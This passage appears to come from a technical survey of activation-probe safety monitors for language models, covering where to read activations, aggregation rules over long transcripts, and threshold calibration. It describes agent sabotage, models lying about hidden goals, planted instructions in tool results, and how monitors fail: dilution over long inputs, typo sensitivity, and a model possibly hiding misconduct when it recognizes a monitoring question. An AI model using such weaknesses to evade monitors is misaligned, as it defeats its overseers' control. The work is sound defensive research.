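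This gain may not carry over fully to deployment. The researchers induced the sabotage with a system prompt, and the SHADE-Arena prompt uses the phrase "side task" for the sabotage. A model that sabotaged a task without instructions would not have that phrase in its context, and the builder would not know in advance which misconduct to ask about.

The builder must also decide whether to keep the model's earlier reasoning in the transcript when asking the question. The software that formats conversations for Qwen3.5 and Nemotron-3 removes it by default. On SHADE-Arena, keeping it lowered the AUROC by 0.13 to 0.17 on Nemotron-3 Nano and by 0.03 to 0.08 on Super. It made almost no difference on Ultra, the largest model. One possible cause of the drops is that only 5.5% of the FIBS transcripts contain reasoning.

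In the answer-key test, keeping the reasoning helped every probe. But the reasoning mentioned the note in 98% to 100% of the dishonest cases and 60% to 74% of the honest ones, so the probes may have partly detected the mention itself.

Removing the reasoning also takes extra compute. A model normally saves its intermediate results for earlier tokens in the KV cache, so when a question is appended, it only has to process the question. If the earlier text changes, the model has to reprocess everything after the change.

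### Prompted probing

In a related method, the appended question describes what the monitor is looking for, and the probe reads the activations before the model answers. Tillman and Mossing tested this method, which they call *prompted probing*, on a version of GPT-4o at OpenAI in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring* (2025). They wrote the conversation out as plain text, added a question such as "Does the passage contain violence?", and trained a linear probe on the activations at the last token before the answer. They suggest that the question makes the model gather the relevant information at that token.

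The main benefit of prompted probing is that it needs fewer labeled examples. In tests on harassment, violence, false answers to factual questions, and the sentiment of film reviews, it was broadly the best method when labels were scarce. Its lead over a plain last-token probe shrank as the training set grew. It also worked well on unfamiliar data. When probes were trained on English text and tested on other languages, or trained on one conversation format and tested on another, the prompted probe matched or beat the plain one in all four comparisons.

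Asking the model and comparing how likely it was to answer "Yes" or "No" was a strong baseline that needed no labels. With enough training data, the probes could beat it, and they did so by a wide margin on false factual answers.

Prompted probing saves less compute than ordinary probing, because the model has to process the rewritten conversation a second time. The amount of extra compute depends on where the question goes. Suppose a monitor checks a 2,000-token conversation for ten types of harm, with a 30-token question for each. If each question comes before the conversation, the model has to process the conversation ten times, or about 20,300 tokens including the questions. If the questions come after it, the model can process the conversation once and reuse that pass for all ten, or 2,300 tokens. Tillman and Mossing found that putting the question only at the end worked almost as well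 as putting it at both ends.

A model might also learn to recognize an appended monitoring question and hide its misconduct when the question appears, as Tillman and Mossing point out. A probe that reads only the original conversation avoids this risk because it gives the model no such cue.

### The last token or all of them

Reading activations at a single token is fragile, even when nobody is trying to evade the monitor. *Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026) measured how ordinary typing errors change activations in three models. Hitting a neighboring key by mistake rotated the activation at the affected token by 43 to 56 degrees on average. Ten tokens later, less than 15% of the change remained. So a typo has little effect on a last-token probe unless it comes near the end of the message.

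They then trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B to detect malicious prompts and added about three small errors to each message, mostly near the end. At a 1% false-positive rate, the last-token probe's recall fell from 97.4% to 85.4%. A small neural network reading the same token lost just as much recall. Probes that read the whole message lost at most 0.5 percentage points.

When the typos affected every second word, reading all tokens was no longer enough by itself to limit the loss. The last-token probe lost 6.9 points. Probes that weighted some tokens more than others lost about 4, but one that averaged over the whole message lost 16.8.

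Other results show that reading more tokens helps only if the probe uses them well. Tillman and Mossing found that a plain probe on GPT-4o did substantially worse with an average over all tokens than with the last token alone. Doda's probes, which were trained only on last tokens, gave false alarms at earlier tokens. Doda then trained a simple statistical model on whole sequences of activations from the same data. It caught 97% to 98% of the wrapped requests and flagged 6% to 15% of the harmless prompts, compared with 23% to 36% for the last-token probes.

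The evidence on model lies also favors reading more tokens. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested probes on seven model organisms' denials of their hidden goals, without a follow-up question. The axial probe, which reads the whole final turn, had a median AUROC of 0.94. Linear probes on the last token reached 0.74 to 0.86 across the four deeper layers. The axial probe is also far more complex, so the extra tokens may account for only part of the gap.

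A builder who wants to keep a last-token probe can add text for it to read. David and colleagues appended a fixed 30-token suffix to each message, retrained the probe to read at the end of the suffix, and discarded the suffix before the model replied. Recall was 99.3% on clean messages and 98.7% on messages with typos near the end. The suffix added less than 4 milliseconds to a single request and 71 to 135 milliseconds to a batch of 32.

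On attacks and harmless prompts from a dataset that the probe had not trained on, the suffix raised accuracy from 77.5% to 81.5%, making the probe about as accurate as the best whole-message probes. But recall at a 1% false-positive rate rose from 38.9% to only 47.2%, so unfamiliar data reduced recall far more than typos did.

For a first version, a builder could train a probe on all the tokens of the input and response, and compare it with a probe that reads only the last token after a short suffix or question is appended. The last-token probe is easier to train but adds text to every check.

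### Matching the position to the misbehavior

| Misbehavior | Where to read | Earliest useful alarm | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request for harmful help | All tokens of the input, or a suffix after it | Before the model writes anything | Disguised or split requests |
| Disguised or split request | Each response token, in the context of the request | Partway through the answer | The user may already have part of the answer |
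| Planted instruction in a tool result | The tool result, then the agent's next tool call | Before the agent's next action | Instructions that resemble ordinary content |
| Unsafe answer from a reasoning model | Reasoning tokens, along with their text | Before the visible answer | The model may still change course |
| Lie to the user | The whole answer, then a follow-up question | After the answer, but before delivery if the system holds it | False statements that the model believes |
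| Sabotage by an agent | A follow-up question after each tool call | Before the call runs, if the system holds it | Misconduct that the question does not cover |

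## Combining token scores over a long transcript

A probe that reads every token of a transcript produces one score per token, and the monitor has to combine these scores into a single number before it can make a decision. The choice of aggregation rule makes a modest difference for a short prompt, but for an input of several hundred thousand tokens it can determine whether the monitor catches nearly every attack or almost none.

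We can compare the rules on an invented transcript of 100,000 tokens. Fifty consecutive tokens contain a harmful request and score +8 each, and the other 99,950 score −2 each. These are scores before the sigmoid, so zero corresponds to a probability of 0.5, and the monitor raises an alarm at anything above zero. In the formulas, *z*ₜ is the score of token *t* and *n* is the number of tokens.

### The mean and the maximum

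The simplest rule is the mean:

mean = (*z*₁ + *z*₂ + … + *z*ₙ) / *n*

In the example, the harmful tokens contribute 400 and the harmless ones −199,900, so the mean is −199,500 / 100,000 = −1.995 and the monitor misses the request. With no harmful tokens, the mean would be −2, only 0.005 lower. With these scores, a fifth of the transcript would have to be harmful for the mean to reach zero.

The maximum takes the highest score anywhere in the transcript:

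maximum = max(*z*₁, *z*₂, …, *z*ₙ)

Here that is +8, however much harmless text there is. But a harmless transcript with one stray token at +8 gets the same score and sets off a false alarm, and a longer transcript is more likely to contain such a token. A single word can change how a probe classifies a message. McKenzie and colleagues wrote a test message about leaving through "emergency exit doors" to pick up a food delivery, and their probe classed it as high-stakes until they removed the word "emergency".

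The mean starts to do worse than the maximum well before 100,000 tokens. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) compares the two rules on detecting hallucinations in answers of up to 256 and up to 1,024 tokens. The maximum had the highest average AUROC for all three models at both lengths. On Mistral-Nemo (12 billion parameters), the maximum's lead over the mean grew from 8.1 points at the shorter limit to 12.1 at the longer one. Only 69 of that model's longer training answers contained hallucinations, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

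### Smoothing over neighboring tokens

A harmful request usually takes more than one token to write, so a monitor can require high scores on several tokens in a row. The *maximum of rolling means* averages the last *w* scores at every position and takes the highest average:

maxₜ (*z*ₜ + *z*ₜ₋₁ + … ) / *w*, with *w* scores in each sum

A ten-token window inside the harmful passage averages +8, so the monitor catches the request at any transcript length. A window with a lone +8 token and nine tokens at −2 averages (8 − 18) / 10 = −1, so it doesn't cause a false alarm.

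The best window is about as long as the passages it has to catch. In a window of 250 tokens, the 50 harmful tokens no longer lift the average above zero. Shorter passages need shorter windows. Five tokens at +8, surrounded by tokens at −2, average +3 in a ten-token window but −0.75 in a 40-token one. Published windows include ten tokens in Google's work, 16 in Anthropic's and 40 in tests by McKenzie and colleagues.

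An *exponential moving average* (EMA) smooths the scores without storing a window. After each token, the monitor updates a single number:

*e*ₜ = α*z*ₜ + (1 − α)*e*ₜ₋₁

The constant α lies between 0 and 1, and each past token's influence is multiplied by 1 − α at every step. The final score is the highest value *e*ₜ reaches. Researchers at Anthropic proposed this rule for probes in 2025 and found it was one of the two best low-compute filters to run before a large text monitor.

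An EMA resists stray tokens better when α is small. Suppose the average has settled at −2 when a lone +8 token arrives. With α = 0.5, the value Kramár and colleagues used, the average jumps to +3 and sets off a false alarm. With α = 0.1, it rises only to −1, the same as with a ten-token window, and the average still crosses zero on the third token of the harmful passage.

### Attention and dilution

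The mean gives every token the same weight. An *attention probe* learns which tokens should count. It computes two numbers for each token, a value *v*ₜ, which measures how harmful the token looks, and an attention score *s*ₜ, which sets its weight:

*A* = Σ exp(*s*ₜ)*v*ₜ / Σ exp(*s*ₜ)

Both sums run over all the tokens. EleutherAI's *attention probes* use several such pairs, called heads, and add a learned weight for a token's position. Kramár and colleagues also use several heads.

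Suppose the harmful tokens in the example have values of +8 and attention scores of 5, and the harmless ones have values of −2 and attention scores of 0. Each harmful token then has a weight of *e*⁵, or about 148, and each harmless one has a weight of 1. In a transcript of 1,000 tokens, the 50 harmful tokens have a total weight of 7,421 and the harmless ones have a total weight of 950, so the weighted average of the values is about 6.9. In a transcript of 100,000 tokens with the same 50 harmful ones, the total weight of the harmless tokens rises to 99,950. The average falls to about −1.3, and the monitor misses the request.

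With these numbers, the score falls below zero at about 30,000 tokens. To bring it back to zero, the harmful tokens would need attention scores of 6.2 at 100,000 tokens and 8.5 at a million, or another 2.3 for every tenfold increase in length. A probe trained only on short texts can separate harmful ones from harmless ones with a much smaller gap in attention scores, so training doesn't push it to learn the larger gap. Text monitors can have a similar problem. *LongGuard* (2026) traced how surrounding text draws a monitor's attention away from an unsafe passage.

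The *softmax probe* of McKenzie and colleagues is a simpler version that computes only one number per token. It uses *z*ₜ/φ as the attention score, where φ is a constant temperature. A low temperature brings the result close to the maximum, and a high one brings it close to the mean. In the example, φ = 1 gives 7.2 and φ = 5 gives −1.96. McKenzie and colleagues chose φ = 5 for their short texts.

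### MultiMax and rolling attention

Google's team designed two rules to avoid dilution. *MultiMax* replaces each head's weighted average with a maximum and adds up the results:

*M* = Σₕ maxₜ *v*ₕ,ₜ

Here *v*ₕ,ₜ is the value that head *h* gives to token *t*. With one head, this is the ordinary maximum. With several heads, the maxima can come from different parts of the transcript, which can cause another kind of false alarm. Suppose each of ten heads gives −0.2 to ordinary tokens, for a total of −2, and +0.8 to one stray token, which is different for each head. No token has a total above −1, but the ten maxima add up to +8.

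The *maximum of rolling means with attention* computes an attention-weighted average inside each short window and then takes the highest one. For one head, the average for the window that ends at token *t* is

*A*ₜ = Σ exp(*s*ⱼ)*v*ⱼ / Σ exp(*s*ⱼ), with *j* running from *t* − *w* + 1 to *t*

and the score is the highest *A*ₜ in the transcript. The default window is ten tokens, so each harmful token shares its average with at most nine others, and the rest of the transcript cannot dilute it.

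However, the attention weights can weaken the protection against stray tokens. If all ten tokens have equal attention scores, a window with one stray +8 token scores −1, the same as with a plain rolling mean. If the stray token has an attention score of 5 and its neighbors have 0, the window scores 7.4. The rule therefore depends on the probe learning to give such tokens little attention.

### Google's test on inputs of up to a million tokens

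Kramár and colleagues compared how well these rules detect requests for help with cyberattacks. For each design, the table shows the results from whichever of the 100 training runs did best on validation data. They trained only the probe in the last row on long inputs.

| Rule | Missed short attacks | Missed long attacks | False alarms on long harmless inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 13.69% | 99.13% | 0.5% |
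| Linear probe, EMA | 11.37% | 1.73% | 13.55% |
| Attention | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| MultiMax, trained with attention | 8.35% | 0.0% | 43.97% |
| MultiMax, trained with MultiMax | 15.31% | 0.4% | 7.76% |
| Maximum of rolling means with attention | 8.58% | 3.03% | 1.23% |
| Attention, trained on long inputs too | 9.40% | 1.34% | 1.17% |

The mean and attention rules do about as well as the others on short attacks but miss nearly all long ones, as expected when many low-scoring tokens dilute a few high scores. The maximum-based rules catch the long attacks, but their false alarm rates differ widely.

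The probe with the highest false alarm rate in the table was trained with attention and used MultiMax only for testing. During training, a token with a low attention score barely affects the result, so training does little to correct its value if it is too high. MultiMax ignores the attention scores and selects those high values. This probably explains why training with MultiMax from the start cut the false alarm rate from 43.97% to 7.76%.

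The team chose the rolling probe for its further experiments. An attention probe trained on long inputs performed about as well, so attention can work on long text with suitable training examples. But training that probe cost 22 times as much.

An automated search with AlphaEvolve started from an attention probe and arrived at rules similar to MultiMax. Its final design takes both the highest and the lowest value of each learned feature across the transcript. This design missed 4.76% of the long attacks and raised false alarms on 1.72% of the long harmless inputs. But the search used some long inputs to score its candidates, which gave it an advantage over the designs that had only short data.

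#### How the team built the long inputs

The long inputs were synthetic. To make the harmless ones, the team took real coding requests, had Gemini suggest related code repositories, and kept those with permissive licenses. They added the code before or after the request until the prompt was close to Gemini's length limit, averaging more than 900,000 tokens. To make the attacks, they put a short harmful request at the start of the code, at the end, or just before the last repository.

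This construction suits rules based on a maximum, because all the evidence of harm is in one short passage and the rest is ordinary code. A real attacker might spread the evidence out. The study's closest test of this used synthetic conversations that turn malicious over several turns, and every rule did poorly on it. The mean missed 63% of these attacks, attention 36% and the rolling probe 26%. The EMA probe missed 5%, but it flagged 75% of harmless conversations on similar topics. The long harmless inputs also lack the tool results, error messages and plans that fill an agent's transcript.

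#### How precise the results are

The better designs differ by less than the uncertainty in their error rates. The miss rates for the probes trained on short inputs are all consistent with a test set of 231 attacks, so 3.03% means seven missed attacks. Sampling error alone allows a true miss rate from about 1.5% to 6%. A false alarm rate of 1.23% means ten of 812 prompts, which allows a true rate from about 0.7% to 2.3%.

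The rates for the attention probe trained on long inputs, 1.34% and 1.17%, do not match whole numbers of cases out of 231 and 812. The team therefore probably tested that probe on a different sample, so its small lead over the rolling probe may not be real.

Random starting points add more uncertainty. Kramár and colleagues estimated how often one design would beat another on overall error if they again trained 100 versions of each and kept the best. The rolling probe beat the plain attention probe more than 99% of the time, but it beat AlphaEvolve's design only 51% of the time. Results for designs tested with MultiMax varied especially widely between starting points.

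The threshold also affects the comparison. The team chose it to minimize a weighted error on validation data, counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as much as a missed attack. An earlier version counted a false alarm 50 times as much. With that weighting, the attention-trained MultiMax probe's false alarm rate on long inputs was 3.82% instead of 43.97%, and it missed 2.16% of long attacks, but it missed 24% of short attacks instead of 8%. The rolling probe had a false alarm rate of 0.37% and missed 9.96% of long attacks.

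The mean and attention trained on short inputs fail whichever weighting is used, since both missed more than 90% of the long attacks with the stricter one. The 43.97% figure, however, depends more on the chosen threshold than on MultiMax itself.

### Short transcripts favor different rules

McKenzie and colleagues got nearly the opposite ranking on conversations of at most 4,000 tokens. Attention, softmax and the mean did best at recognizing when someone had a lot at stake. The maximum and the rolling mean came close only on medical dialogues, one of the six test sets. The researchers suggest that the stakes of a conversation often depend on all of its words, while the medical dialogues may contain single words that reveal the stakes.

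In Google's tests on short text, the attention probe also did slightly better than the rolling probe, with a median AUROC of 0.983 compared with 0.979 across nine public datasets on subjects such as ethics and news. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* likewise concludes that the best way to combine tokens depends on the behavior and the data.

Attention has its own weakness on short text, because harmless words can get most of the weight. In one of McKenzie and colleagues' examples, the word "jammer" had a high value, but "research" and "purposes" had higher attention scores, and the probe classed the message as low-stakes. Adding a harmless request can also lower the score, as happened when the researchers put a request for a three-day Barcelona itinerary before a request for instructions on harassing people.

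The choice of rule for combining token scores depends on where the evidence is. If the monitor has to recognize a quality of the whole conversation, and conversations are short, attention is a good default. If it has to find a short harmful passage in a large document, it needs a maximum over short windows or training on long examples. The covariance and axial probes from Hollinsworth and colleagues combine the tokens inside the probe, so the builder does not choose a separate rule.

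### Updating the score in constant memory

A monitor that runs while the model writes its reply must update its result after every token. Kramár and colleagues show that a monitor using attention can do this by storing just two numbers per head, even though each new token changes the relative weight of all the earlier ones.

Let *Z*ₙ be the total weight after *n* tokens, Σ exp(*s*ₜ), and *A*ₙ the weighted average at that point. The sum of all the weighted values is then *Z*ₙ*A*ₙ, so the monitor does not need to store the individual tokens. When token *n* + 1 arrives, it adds one term to each sum:

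*Z*ₙ₊₁ = *Z*ₙ + exp(*s*ₙ₊₁)

*A*ₙ₊₁ = (*Z*ₙ*A*ₙ + exp(*s*ₙ₊₁)*v*ₙ₊₁) / *Z*ₙ₊₁

Now let β = exp(*s*ₙ₊₁) / *Z*ₙ₊₁, the new token's share of the total weight. The earlier tokens have the remaining share, *Z*ₙ / *Z*ₙ₊₁ = 1 − β. Substituting both into the second equation gives

*A*ₙ₊₁ = (1 − β)*A*ₙ + β*v*ₙ₊₁ = *A*ₙ + β(*v*ₙ₊₁ − *A*ₙ)

This has the same form as an EMA, except that β is not constant and tends to shrink as the total weight grows. As β shrinks, each new token changes the average less, which is the same dilution as before. In the running example, the first harmful token has a β of 0.135 if it follows 950 harmless tokens, but only 0.0015 if it follows 99,950.

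In practice, the total weight can become too large for the computer to represent, so the monitor stores its logarithm, ℓₙ = ln *Z*ₙ. If *m* is the larger of ℓₙ and *s*ₙ₊₁, the update is

ℓₙ₊₁ = *m* + ln(exp(ℓₙ − *m*) + exp(*s*ₙ₊₁ − *m*))

Both exponents are zero or negative, so neither exponential can exceed 1. The monitor then gets β from exp(*s*ₙ₊₁ − ℓₙ₊₁).

With running scores, the position of the harmful passage also matters. If the request opens the 100,000-token transcript, the attention score is +8 after the first 50 tokens and stays above zero for about the next 30,000. A monitor that checks after every token therefore catches the request, but one that checks only at the end misses it. If the request comes last, the score never rises above −1.3, and both monitors miss it.

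The other rules need little memory too. The maximum stores one number, and MultiMax stores one per head. The rolling probe stores the values and attention scores of the last ten tokens for each head, along with the highest result so far. In every case, total computation grows linearly with transcript length.

### Training on one label per exchange

A monitor that scores unfinished text has to learn from examples with one label for the whole exchange. If the builder applies that label to every token, a harmful and a harmless exchange with the same opening give the probe identical activations for that opening, labeled "harmful" once and "harmless" once. The probe's best prediction for the opening is then a probability of 0.5.

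Cunningham and colleagues change the training in two ways to avoid this. First, they smooth the scores by replacing *z*ₜ at each position with *z̄*ₜ, the mean of the last 16 token scores, so that one very high score cannot make a whole exchange look harmful.

Second, they weight the loss, which is the quantity that training tries to minimize:

loss = Σ *w*ₜ · ℓ(*y*, σ(*z̄*ₜ)), where *w*ₜ = exp(*z̄*ₜ/τ) / Σ exp(*z̄*ⱼ/τ)

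Here *y* is the label of the exchange, and ℓ is the cross-entropy loss, which is −ln *p* for a harmful exchange and −ln(1 − *p*) for a harmless one, with *p* = σ(*z̄*ₜ). The temperature τ is 1. The sums begin at the 16th token, where the first full window ends. Positions where the probe gives a high score get almost all the weight.

Suppose a harmful exchange begins with 100 harmless positions, each with a smoothed score of −4, followed by 20 positions at +4. Each opening position has a loss of about 4.02, because the exchange is labeled harmful but the probe scores the position as harmless. In an ordinary average over positions, the loss would be 3.35, nearly all of it from the opening, and training would push the opening's scores up. In the weighted average, the opening has only 0.17% of the total weight and the loss is 0.025, so the probe can score the opening as harmless with almost no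 penalty.

The same weights also penalize false alarms heavily. If an exchange with these scores is harmless, the 20 positions at +4 are mistakes, and the weighted loss is 4.01, compared with 0.68 for an ordinary average. This penalty suits deployment, where a single alarm can block the rest of a reply. The probe also cannot reduce the loss by scoring everything as harmless. The weights always add up to 1, so a harmful exchange with −4 at every position has a loss of 4.02.

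The weights depend on the signed value of *z̄*ₜ, not its absolute value. If they used the absolute value, a confident score of −4 in a harmless opening would get as much weight as a score of +4, and the original problem would return.

#### What the ablation found

Cunningham and colleagues tested both changes on the recorded attacks they also used to compare layers. Smoothing and weighting each helped, and the probe with both did best. Of the window sizes they tried, about 16 tokens worked best, and much shorter or longer windows did worse.

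They also tried training on the *cumulative maximum*, the highest probability the probe has given so far. This matches deployment closely, since an alarm can't be taken back once raised. But at each position only the highest-scoring point so far affects the training update, which can make the probe hard to train. To make training easier, another version starts with the ordinary probabilities and gradually shifts to the cumulative maximum. The smoothed, weighted loss did better than both.

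In deployment, an exponential moving average (EMA) replaces the 16-token window, so the monitor stores one number instead of the last 16 scores. An EMA was not tried in training. The test exchanges had at most 20,000 tokens, so the result does not show how well the probe would work on inputs as long as Google's.

### Reducing false alarms on technical text

Smoothing over 16 tokens does not help much if a harmless conversation contains whole passages of alarming vocabulary. For example, a biologist may use the same terms as someone planning an attack. He, Sel and colleagues (2026), a team that included Anthropic researchers, argue in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* that softmax weighting and taking the maximum make this problem worse, because a few high-scoring parts of the transcript decide the result.

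Their method keeps the 16-token windows but trains on the average of the eight highest-scoring ones:

*z* = (sum of the 8 highest *z̄*ₜ) / 8

One approach penalizes uneven scores across the places the probe flags as suspicious, but only in harmless exchanges. A harmful exchange may contain evidence in separate passages, and applying the penalty there tended to worsen detection.

They report that this raised recall at a 1% false-positive rate by 35.55% relative to strong earlier methods. The largest gains came on a private set of biology conversations, some of which broke the rules on weapons. They measured performance on this set with a version of AUROC that covers only false-positive rates from 0.1% to 10% and weights the low end more heavily. On Llama-3.1-8B, their probe scored 68.3%, compared with 53.5% for the softmax probe and 19.6% for Google's rolling design. The low score for Google's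 design fits the concern that attention inside a short window can let a single alarming term through.

On other data, the advantage was much smaller or absent. When the harmless examples were ordinary chatbot conversations, Google's design came within three points on Llama-3.1-8B and was two points ahead on Gemma 2. In tests on chemical weapons, switching from Anthropic's weighted loss to the average of eight windows raised the score on Llama-3.1-8B from 78.9% to 81.0%, with a standard deviation of 2.8 points across training runs.

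The rule also requires less separate evidence than it might seem to, because neighboring windows overlap. Each token appears in 16 windows, so one stray token can affect all eight of the highest. In deployment, He and colleagues use an EMA with α = 0.1 instead of the average of eight windows. The benefit must therefore come from the weights the probe learns, probably because training spreads its corrections over more of the text.

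Long, harmless expert conversations are still difficult even for this probe. The exchanges in its weapons tests were far shorter than many agent transcripts, averaging about 3,000 tokens.

### Testing a rule at several lengths

A builder can find out whether a rule suffers from dilution without training a new probe:

1. Take short harmful examples that the monitor already catches.
2. Insert each one into harmless text of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 tokens, and up to the longest input the product accepts. Put it at the start, in the middle and at the end.
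3. Run the harmless text alone through the monitor as well.
4. Keep the threshold fixed, and record the misses and false alarms at each length.

If misses rise with transcript length, the rule averages over too much text. If false alarms rise, too few tokens can set off the alarm, and a longer window or a lower α may help. The harmless text should come from the product, because a rule that works on a million tokens of code may still raise false alarms on a long conversation between two chemists.

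## Setting the threshold and counting false alarms

After choosing an aggregation rule, the builder has to set the alarm threshold. A high AUROC is little help with this, because harmful exchanges are rare and the monitor has hundreds of chances to be wrong during a long task.

### Rare harm and the base rate

Suppose a service handles ten million exchanges a day, of which 100 are harmful. Its monitor has a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 0.05%, one-twentieth of the 1% rate at which researchers often report recall. Each day the monitor raises 80 correct alarms and about 5,000 false ones, so only about 1.6% of its alarms are correct.

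In general, if *q* is the share of exchanges that are harmful, *R* the recall and *F* the false-positive rate, then

share of alarms that are correct = *qR* / (*qR* + (1 − *q*)*F*)

Here *q* is 0.00001. For half of the alarms to be correct at the same recall, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.0008%, or eight in every million harmless exchanges.

AUROC doesn't show this problem clearly. If harmful and harmless scores both followed bell curves of the same width, the monitor in the example would have an AUROC of about 0.998. At the same false-positive rate, a monitor with an AUROC of 0.99 would catch only 50 of the 100 harmful exchanges, and one with an AUROC of 0.95 would catch 17. Real scores don't follow such regular curves, so the builder has to measure recall at the planned threshold.

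Whether 5,000 false alarms a day are too many depends on what an alarm does. If a person spends five minutes on each alarm, the service needs more than 50 full-time reviewers. If an alarm cuts off the reply, about 5,000 harmless exchanges a day end early. If it only sends the exchange to a text monitor, the extra work is negligible compared with handling ten million exchanges.

### What one alarm covers

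The *alarm unit* is the token, step, exchange or whole task that one alarm affects. If a single false alarm stops an agent's task, the unit is the task, even if the monitor checks every step.

A task with many checks has many chances of a false alarm. If each check has a false-positive rate of *p* and the checks are independent, a harmless task with *n* checks sets off at least one alarm with probability

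1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

| Checks per task | 5% per check | 1% per check | 0.1% per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 40.1% | 9.6% | 1.0% |
| 20 | 64.2% | 18.2% | 2.0% |
| 200 | over 99.9% | 86.6% | 18.1% |

A monitor with a false-alarm rate of 1% per step would interrupt about 87% of harmless 200-step tasks. To interrupt only 1% of them, it would need a rate of about 0.005% per step.

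In practice, a monitor's checks are rarely independent. Suppose it watches 1,000 harmless tasks of 200 steps each, and 1% of the 200,000 steps set off an alarm. If all 2,000 alarms fall in the same ten tasks, only 1% of tasks have a false alarm. If the alarms are independent, about 866 tasks have at least one. If they are spread evenly, two to a task, every task has a false alarm. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) gives the general limits: for tasks of *n* steps with a false-alarm rate of *p* per step, the rate per task lies between *p* and *np*, capped at 100%. An operator therefore cannot work out how many tasks the monitor will interrupt from the rate per step alone, even if that rate was measured on many steps.

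Steps within a task usually resemble each other, so the true figure is probably well below the one that assumes independent checks. The false alarms then affect fewer people, but affect them repeatedly. An administrator whose agent edits firewall rules all day might have nearly every task stopped.

Checking more often does not make up for a weak signal. *When Local Monitors Miss Compositional Harm* (2026) analyzes attacks that an adversary splits across several cooperating agents so that each piece looks harmless. If the monitor raises an alarm whenever any piece looks suspicious, more checks catch more attacks mainly by raising more false alarms.

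A builder can keep the false alarm rate per task within a budget in two ways, both of which appear in *Valid Early Detection of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026), a study of image generators that reproduce their training images. The first, the Bonferroni method, divides the budget by the number of checks. With a budget of 5% and 200 checks, each check gets 0.025%. This works however the checks are correlated, because the rate per task can't exceed the sum of the rates per check. But it sets the threshold higher than necessary when false alarms cluster, and measuring such a small rate takes a lot of data.

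The second way is to run the monitor over whole harmless tasks, record the highest score each one reaches, and set the threshold from those maxima. This accounts for the correlation without estimating it. But it requires calibration tasks as long as the real ones, because a longer task has more chances to reach a high score.

*ConfGuard* (2026) compared calibrating on separate windows with calibrating on whole trajectories. Its monitor guards AI agents that plan engine maintenance and is not an activation probe, but it has the same problem of repeated checks. With a false-alarm budget of 5%, calibrating on separate windows gave an average rate of 9.8% on engines that ran until they failed. Calibrating on whole trajectories kept every monitor under 5% on both datasets.

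### How many harmless cases a threshold needs

If you set the threshold at the score that 5% of a harmless sample exceeds, the true false-positive rate will be above 5% about half the time, because the sample may happen to contain too few high scores. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, set thresholds this way on 1,000 simulated datasets. Each dataset had 1,000 examples, about half of which were the equivalent of harmless ones. Only about half of the thresholds had a true false-positive rate below 5%, and cross-validation did no better.

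To fix this, they set the threshold a little higher, by an amount that depends on the sample size. The simplest version uses the highest score in the sample. Let *t* be the score, unknown to the builder, that exactly 5% of all harmless cases exceed. The threshold is too low only if every case in the sample scored below *t*. Each case has a 0.95 probability of scoring below *t*, so the probability that *m* independent cases all do is 0.95ᵐ. With 59 cases, this probability drops below 5%.

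For a false-positive budget α and an accepted risk δ of exceeding it, the smallest usable sample is

*m* ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

| False-positive budget | Independent harmless cases needed at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.05% | 5,990 |

With more than the minimum number of harmless cases, the builder can lower the threshold and catch more harmful cases. Given 10,000 harmless cases and a false-alarm budget of 0.1%, the obvious method would let ten of them exceed the threshold. The method of Tong and colleagues allows only four, so that the builder can be 95% sure the true false-alarm rate is within the budget.

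The calculation assumes that the cases are independent, so two hundred steps from one task count as one case. It also assumes that the cases come from the same source as those the monitor will run on, and that the probe was not trained on them. The formula covers only false alarms, so a threshold too high for any case to reach would pass easily, even though the monitor would catch no misbehavior.

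A weaker guarantee takes less data. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that keeps the false-alarm rate within budget on average over many possible calibration samples. It needs 19 harmless cases for a 5% budget and 999 for 0.1%. But the false-alarm rate at any single threshold may still exceed the budget, and an operator usually has one product and one threshold, so the stricter guarantee is a better fit when false alarms cause serious problems.

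Schirmer and colleagues tested both methods on scores from external models that judged the text. Each method used a single threshold for the whole sequence, and a harmless sequence counted as a false alarm if its score crossed the threshold at any step. The false-alarm rate stayed within the chosen limit on two sets of harmful conversations. On one set, where the scoring model had been trained for that exact task, the monitor caught nearly all the harmful cases. On the other, which used a general-purpose safety model, it never caught more than 80%. Calibration can limit false alarms, but the share of harmful cases caught still depends on how informative the score is.

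### An audit of four activation monitors

Gao applied these rules to activation monitors in four settings and got respectable results in two, where activations clearly helped. On the high-stakes conversations of McKenzie and colleagues, monitors that combined activations with text reached an AUROC of 0.957. They caught 64% of the cases at a threshold certified for a 5% false-positive rate, while the text features alone caught 38%. At predicting whether a small Llama model would refuse a request, the combined monitors reached an AUROC of 0.935 and caught 72% of the cases at a threshold certified for the same false-positive rate.

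The third setting was AgentDojo, a benchmark in which tool results contain planted instructions. The monitor read the activations of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model just after the planted text arrived, to predict whether the agent would follow the instructions. One version averaged the activations over the whole request and had an AUROC of 0.922. But at the threshold for a 5% false-positive rate, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent followed the instructions, and at the threshold for a 10% rate, it caught four.

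Other monitors had the opposite problem. With thresholds meant for a 10% false-positive rate, a probe on the last token raised false alarms in 18.7% of harmless cases, and a text-based monitor and a combined one each did so in 20.0%. Gao had calibrated these thresholds correctly on 100 harmless cases. If the 75 harmless test cases had come from the same distribution, the last-token probe would have had a 0.17% chance of raising at least this many false alarms. The test used different user tasks from the calibration set, which was apparently enough to nearly double the rate.

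The fourth setting, a set of web tasks in customer-management software, had only 23 independent harmless cases. That is too few to certify even a 10% false-alarm rate, so Gao set no threshold, although the probe had an AUROC of 0.874. Reporting zero false alarms on these cases would have been accurate, but it would not have shown that the true rate was below 10%.

The AgentDojo figures are weak evidence about activation monitors in general. The study included 38 harmful cases, short of its preset minimum of 40, and used one small model, one layer and one kind of attack. The text-based monitor did no better at the 5% setting, where it caught two of the 38 cases.

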